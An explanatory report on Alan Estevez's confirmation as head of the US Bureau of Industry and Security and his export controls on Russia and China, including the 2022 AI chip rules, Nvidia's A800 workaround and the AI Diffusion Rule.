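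An extension would make it much harder for those companies to replace American chips with foreign ones. It would also give foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American tools from their factories, a version of Toomey's concern about acting alone. When Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina had asked Estevez in September whether the rule had worked against Huawei, Estevez called it "an important tool" but did not say whether it had. He returned to the subject in the chip rules he later issued.

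Cotton lifted his hold in November after Estevez wrote to him that he would "aggressively" police technology exports to China, according to Reuters' *Tom Cotton drops opposition to vote on Biden choice*. Estevez had made a similar promise in September, when he told the Banking Committee in his opening statement that he would "aggressively detect violations" of export controls. Both pledges were about enforcement and left open how strict the rules themselves should be, which was the main subject of the senators' letter.

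### Menendez and the firearms

Menendez's objection concerned gun exports, not China. In March 2020 the Trump administration had moved licensing for exports of semiautomatic pistols, assault rifles and similar firearms from the State Department to Commerce. Commerce's list was less restrictive, and the move ended congressional review of such sales. Biden had promised during his campaign to reverse the move. Menendez, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the president could do so by regulation, without waiting for Congress.

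He asked Estevez whether Biden had made that promise and whether the president had personally decided to keep it. He also asked why Commerce was not telling Congress about pending sales, how many weapons it had approved, and for which countries. In a single reply, Estevez recounted the rule's history, said that the firearms still needed export licenses, and noted that the transfer had begun under Obama, but he did not answer any of the questions.

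As a nominee, Estevez could hardly announce the president's decision on firearms. Commerce staff were helping him, so he could perhaps have given some totals, although ECRA restricts what the department may disclose about individual licenses. Menendez complained of "non-answers" and refused to let the Senate expedite the nomination.

His hold outlasted Cotton's by more than four months. Meanwhile, on December 14, the Senate confirmed Thea Kendler, who had testified alongside Estevez, as the assistant secretary in charge of BIS's licensing work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senate rules would normally have sent Estevez's nomination back to the president at the end of the year, but an order printed in the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (2021) kept nominations pending except for a long list that did not include his.

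For the second time, a senator was holding up Estevez's nomination over a policy he had not made. In 2013, John Cornyn had delayed it because he objected to the purchase of Russian helicopters. The Senate ended that delay by voting to close debate, whereas this time the administration negotiated.

### Russia changes the job

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, while Estevez was still awaiting confirmation. BIS quickly restricted exports to Russia's defense, aerospace and maritime sectors. The controls also covered goods made abroad with US software, technology or equipment, as Banking Committee chairman Brown (2022) later described. BIS had previously used that kind of control to cut off one Chinese company and was now applying it to a whole country's industries.

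By the end of March, officials at the bureau had helped bring together 33 countries that were restricting exports to Russia, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Estevez's nomination had been mainly about China, but he would now also have to keep together a coalition that others had started and enforce its rules during a war.

The invasion of Ukraine strengthened his supporters' case for confirming him quickly. On March 7, the Aerospace Industries Association (2022) wrote to Senate leaders on behalf of more than 320 companies, urging them to confirm him immediately. Its members also had a commercial interest, since American aerospace and defense exports had totaled $90.6 billion in 2020. A commentator in DC Velocity argued that Estevez's experience of wars and coalitions made him an even better choice for the Ukraine crisis than for trade with China.

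Menendez relented on March 31, saying that Raimondo and her team had "engaged constructively" on his concerns. The Senate confirmed Estevez that day without a recorded vote (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2022). Wolf, whom the White House had passed over for the job, welcomed the result and said it was critical to have an under secretary in place.

Raimondo welcomed Estevez to the department on April 19, 2022. In the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), she mentioned the bureau's work on holding Russia accountable before its work on competition with China.

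## What did he do and say as head of export controls, and what came after?

When Estevez arrived at BIS in April 2022, a coalition against Russia was already working. Six months later he issued rules on China. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described them as the most expansive export control action in decades. The rules took up most of his remaining time in office, and most criticism of him concerned China.

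### Keeping parts out of Russian weapons

The United States had sold Russia relatively little before the war, so American controls alone would have done limited damage. The coalition eventually included 38 allies and partners. Estevez (2024), in *Keynote Remarks BIS Update Conference 2024*, reported that BIS agents had detained 559 shipments bound for Russia, worth more than $284 million, between the invasion and the end of 2023. The bureau had also added more than 900 parties to the Entity List during the war, including nearly 250 in countries other than Russia and Belarus, because much of the evasion went through middlemen there.

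In October 2022 Estevez said the evasion he saw was "not massive". By March 2024 he had acknowledged that American-designed parts were turning up in Iranian drones and Russian weapons, and had asked companies to look harder at their distributors. He argued that the controls had still raised Russia's costs and forced it to buy arms from Iran and North Korea. Those purchases fit his account, though Russia might have needed them anyway in such a long war.

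Estevez complained throughout his tenure about BIS's resources. The bureau had 150 agents for more than 30 million export transactions a year. License applications had doubled since 2012 to over 40,000 a year, while the budget for core export control work, adjusted for inflation, had stayed flat since 2010. His staff used computer systems from 2006 and 2008, and had to search by hand to find every license for a given company on the Entity List.

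The bureau's largest penalty in these years was $300 million, which the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 over sales to Huawei. Seagate had kept selling to Huawei after its only two competitors stopped. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion, so the fine was a little over a quarter of that. Estevez later said that BIS had first sought a larger fine, and that it had to weigh legal caps on fines and whether a case was worth taking to court.

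### The rules of October 7, 2022

In July 2022 Estevez told Congress that he had ordered a top-to-bottom review of export controls on China. Some House members were already impatient and asked why the United States was waiting for an invasion of Taiwan before restricting more high-tech exports, according to *House Foreign Affairs Committee Talks China Export Controls, CHIPS Act* by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America.

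The October rules were the review's first big result. Estevez explained them three weeks later at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The rules required companies to get a license to send China the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers. BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to those chips as well, so a Chinese firm could no longer design one and have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make it.

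BIS also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the limit was 14 nanometers, a label for a manufacturing generation (smaller numbers are more advanced). Two kinds of memory chip had separate limits. Foreign-owned factories in China could get licenses case by case, while Chinese-owned ones faced a presumption of denial. BIS also restricted American components for these machines, so China could not use them to build its own. Factories making older chips, such as those for washing machines or car airbags, could continue as before.

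The most unusual part barred "US persons", which covers citizens and permanent residents, from helping China's advanced factories without a license. When a reporter asked how many people had left their jobs because of it, Estevez said he did not know. He said he was "not trying to go after the billing clerk" and promised guidance on who was covered.

*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) records that BIS issued the package as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. Estevez had told Senator Toomey in 2021 that he would give companies time to comment on new rules, but most could comment on this one only afterwards. He told CNAS that the rules had not come as a complete shock to the industry, since BIS had talked to companies beforehand and some already faced similar restrictions.

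### How the A800 got through

BIS's chip restriction required a license only for chips that reached both of two thresholds. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, found this gap within weeks.

The first measured computing power by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992, over the 4,800 threshold.

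The second measured how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, and the threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. That speed matters because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that must constantly share results. The A100 ran at exactly 600, so it needed a license.

Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing score of 4,992 but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could sell it freely because it exceeded the computing threshold but not the link-speed threshold. The company later did the same with a newer chip, whose Chinese version was the H800.

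In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed from the test, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a license, including the A800. BIS also added a second test for less powerful chips that had a lot of computing power for their size, to keep buyers from combining several of them instead.

Estevez acknowledged the mistake in his last weeks in office. "We didn't get the parameter exactly right," he said at a CSIS event on January 14, 2025, published as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. He had never made a semiconductor, he said, and hardly anyone on his team had either. They learned from the Commerce Department's new office for chip subsidies, from chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, and from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

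Because of the error, Chinese companies could for about a year legally buy chips nearly as useful for AI as the ones BIS meant to deny them. Estevez's host at CSIS, Gregory Allen, pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used H800s to train a model that competed with American models on some measures.

China also adapted to being unable to buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its factories used older ones to print each layer in several passes, a slow method that wastes many chips and would ruin a business without state subsidies. On December 2, 2024, BIS responded by further restricting chipmaking equipment and adding about 120 Chinese toolmakers, by Estevez's count, to the Entity List.

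### Why he saw AI chips as a military matter

At CNAS, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, suggested that the October rules might hurt China's economy more than its military. Estevez replied that he had been the Pentagon's chief logistician and its number two weapons buyer, so letting an adversary use American technology "just goes against the grain for me". He added that the best chips went into better sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons. He said the economic harm could be a consideration, but national security would outrank it.

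When an online viewer asked how export controls helped to deter China, Estevez compared them to "phase zero", an old military planning term for shaping a situation before any fighting starts. He said he would expect further controls if something began to happen in the Taiwan Strait.

In January 2025 he made the case for AI more directly, saying that in military use it "enhances command and control, enhances targeting, enhances logistics, enhances autonomous warfare".

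He spoke about other dangers from AI. In 2022 and 2023 he said that China was using it to suppress its own people, and he told Congress that the chips in consumer goods could also run mass surveillance in Xinjiang. In 2025 he mentioned deepfakes and warned that the next generation of models would help with cyberattacks and with developing biological weapons. In all these cases someone uses AI to do harm. At CSIS he did not mention that an AI system might escape its operators' control.

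In 2024, his bureau went beyond export controls by proposing, under President Biden's executive order on AI, to require companies to report to the government if they were training large models that could threaten national security.

### The companies and the allies

American toolmakers had the most obvious complaint, because Japanese and Dutch rivals could still sell to China and might take their business there for good. Lam Research, one of the largest American toolmakers, told investors in October 2022 that the rules would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in revenue the next year.

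Estevez told CNAS that no company had told him the rules would ruin it. He said companies wanted clarity and the same rules for their competitors. He also said that about 11 of the restricted tools came only from American companies, which gave him time to reach a deal before foreign firms could develop their own. This was a reasonable answer for those tools, but it made the companies' prospects depend on a deal he did not yet have.

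He had chosen to go first because, he said, BIS had the rule ready and acting alone would show allies that the United States was willing to bear some of the cost. When a reporter asked why Japan and the Netherlands should accept similar losses without compensation, he replied that China threatened them too and that Washington would share intelligence about it. He also thought some governments privately liked having the United States play "the bad guy".

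The gamble mostly worked. News of an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands came out in January 2023. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment from that July, and the Netherlands brought in its own licensing rules in September. Estevez would not describe the deals in public, and when Representative Kathy Manning asked about them in February 2023, he offered to explain in a closed hearing.

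He was less consistent about how much lost sales should matter. "We do not balance trade with national security," he said in 2022, although even then he saw no point in banning a product that China could easily buy elsewhere. By 2025 he was describing export controls as a tightrope. If a control hurt an American company so badly that the country lost its lead in innovation, he said, that was also a national security risk.

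Other critics argued that the controls would push China to build its own chip industry faster. Estevez replied that Beijing had already set that goal in its 2015 industrial plan, long before the controls, and that American restrictions on parts were slowing it down. The plan's date supports his point about China's intentions, but the controls could still have sped up the effort by giving Chinese chip buyers more reason to switch to local suppliers when they could no longer buy the best American products.

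### The fight over licenses

House Republicans thought BIS was far too generous with export licenses. The main critic among them was Michael McCaul of Texas, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee from 2023. At the committee's hearing *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023), he said that from January to March 2022 BIS had denied only 8 percent of applications to sell to Chinese companies on the Entity List and had approved more than $23 billion worth.

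Estevez answered that the Entity List "is not a blanket embargo" and that the licensing policy for Huawei, which still allowed some sales below 5G, dated from the Trump administration. He had told CNAS that approval rates were misleading because companies rarely apply for a license they know BIS will refuse. For China as a whole, he put the rate at about 67 percent, not the often-quoted 95 percent, because BIS returned many applications with questions and never heard back from the companies.

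He was right that the rates are a poor measure of how strict the policy was. The dollar amounts are harder to dismiss, although a license sets only the maximum a company may ship, and many ship less. McCaul's figures also covered a period that ended on the day the Senate confirmed Estevez, so they reflect the policy he inherited. McCaul's stronger point was that Estevez now had the authority to change that policy, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in a statement that day.

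Estevez told the hearing that the Huawei policy was "under assessment". McCaul wrote to him within a week to ask what that meant. In May 2024, more than a year after the hearing, BIS moved closer to McCaul's position by revoking some licenses for sales to Huawei, including ones held by Intel and Qualcomm.

Representative Young Kim of California gave different numbers, saying that BIS had listed 147 Chinese entities in 2020, 85 in 2021 and 68 in 2022. Estevez said he did not see a decline and pointed to 160 additions since Biden took office. That total is consistent with her figures, so it did not rebut the decline she described. The pace later picked up. The total had passed 300 by March 2024, so BIS added nearly as many entities in the 13 months after the hearing as in the two years before it.

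Kim also asked why CRRC, a Chinese train maker on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, was not on the Entity List. "We are not the PRC," Estevez told her. "We do not make it up." He said he needed specific evidence because the Entity List, unlike the Pentagon's list, had consequences for companies.

Estevez's hardest test came in late summer 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer chip from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The chip was much more advanced than the 14-nanometer limit BIS had set. Ten House Republicans, including four committee chairs, wrote to Estevez demanding action against both companies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC* (2023). At a hearing in March 2024, he said SMIC had "potentially" broken American law by making such chips with US equipment it had bought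 earlier, but he would not say whether BIS was investigating, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024).

At the same hearing, McCaul said that a company on the Entity List can change its name overnight, and he asked about controlling whole sectors instead. Estevez agreed, calling that approach "way more effective" for both industry and enforcement, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China* (2024). The October 2022 rules had taken this approach by covering all of China.

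In January 2025 a Reuters reporter asked him whether American policy had failed, given that Huawei had only grown stronger. He said export controls were not meant to put companies out of business, and a 7-nanometer chip in a phone was not a security concern in itself. The important question was where the chips came from. Allen said he had heard that TSMC, not SMIC, had made the great majority of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips, and took this as proof that SMIC was struggling. SMIC may well have been struggling, but the foreign direct product rule was supposed to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, so this was also a serious failure of enforcement. Estevez said TSMC had worked with BIS to stop the production.

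### Who made the decisions

Estevez said he ordered the China review and met his staff weekly to ask what they should control next. The strategy behind it came from the White House. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, said the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and would seek as large a lead as possible. The October rules fit that aim. When a CNAS researcher asked Estevez whether the chip threshold would rise as technology improved, he said he expected it to stay the same, which leaves Chinese buyers further behind each year.

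Raimondo had recruited Estevez for his national security background, and he said she told him to "go protect national security". He recalled Sunday afternoon phone calls with her and Sullivan about a single technical parameter. He also named Sullivan, Raimondo and Thea Kendler, his assistant secretary, among those who made the calls in the talks with Japan and the Netherlands.

The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments voted on individual licenses and Entity List additions. Estevez told the House in 2023 that only 1.1 percent of those discussions reached even the assistant secretaries. He therefore had more influence over the bureau's priorities and rules than over most of its daily decisions, and he does not deserve sole credit or blame for the chip policy.

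### The last rules

BIS was still issuing rules in the administration's final week. One banned key Chinese and Russian software and hardware from connected cars. Estevez feared a foreign government could use such technology to collect data or disable vehicles. The most ambitious of the rules was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 13, 2025, which required a license to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere.

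The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners had nearly free access to the chips, and countries such as China and Russia remained cut off. Most countries were in the middle group, and each could import only a limited number of chips unless its government or data center operators met American security conditions. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

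Nvidia objected publicly that the rule would weaken American leadership in AI. Estevez told CSIS the next day that normal business could continue. A bank building its own server farm, for example, could buy up to about 1,700 chips without a license, and only a few companies built data centers on a global scale. Asked why BIS was rushing out so many rules, he said that new officials can lose months just learning how to issue one. They would have 120 days to adjust this one.

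In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it had never enforced.

### After BIS

Estevez left office in January 2025 with the rest of the Biden administration. In March the Senate confirmed his successor, Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer who had served in the Commerce Department during Trump's first term.

In May 2025 Estevez, who is not a lawyer, joined the law firm Covington as a senior advisor on foreign investment reviews and trade controls. The firm said he would give clients "targeted, strategic, and practical compliance and policy advice". China hawks had objected to similar work by Kevin Wolf when he and Estevez were candidates for the BIS job. At CSIS in January, an online viewer had asked Estevez when it was ethical for former BIS officials to work for companies that wanted weaker controls. He said he had no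 problem with companies arguing their case, and that people deserved the best representation.

His main controls on China stayed in place after he left office, but the Trump administration has applied them differently. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200's computing score is more than three times the level at which BIS requires a license.

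The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which also tightened other controls. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. They also need one for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, with an exception for American companies that report on their shipments. BIS called the data center restriction "a logical extension of existing controls", referring to the license requirement for Chinese companies that it had introduced under Estevez.
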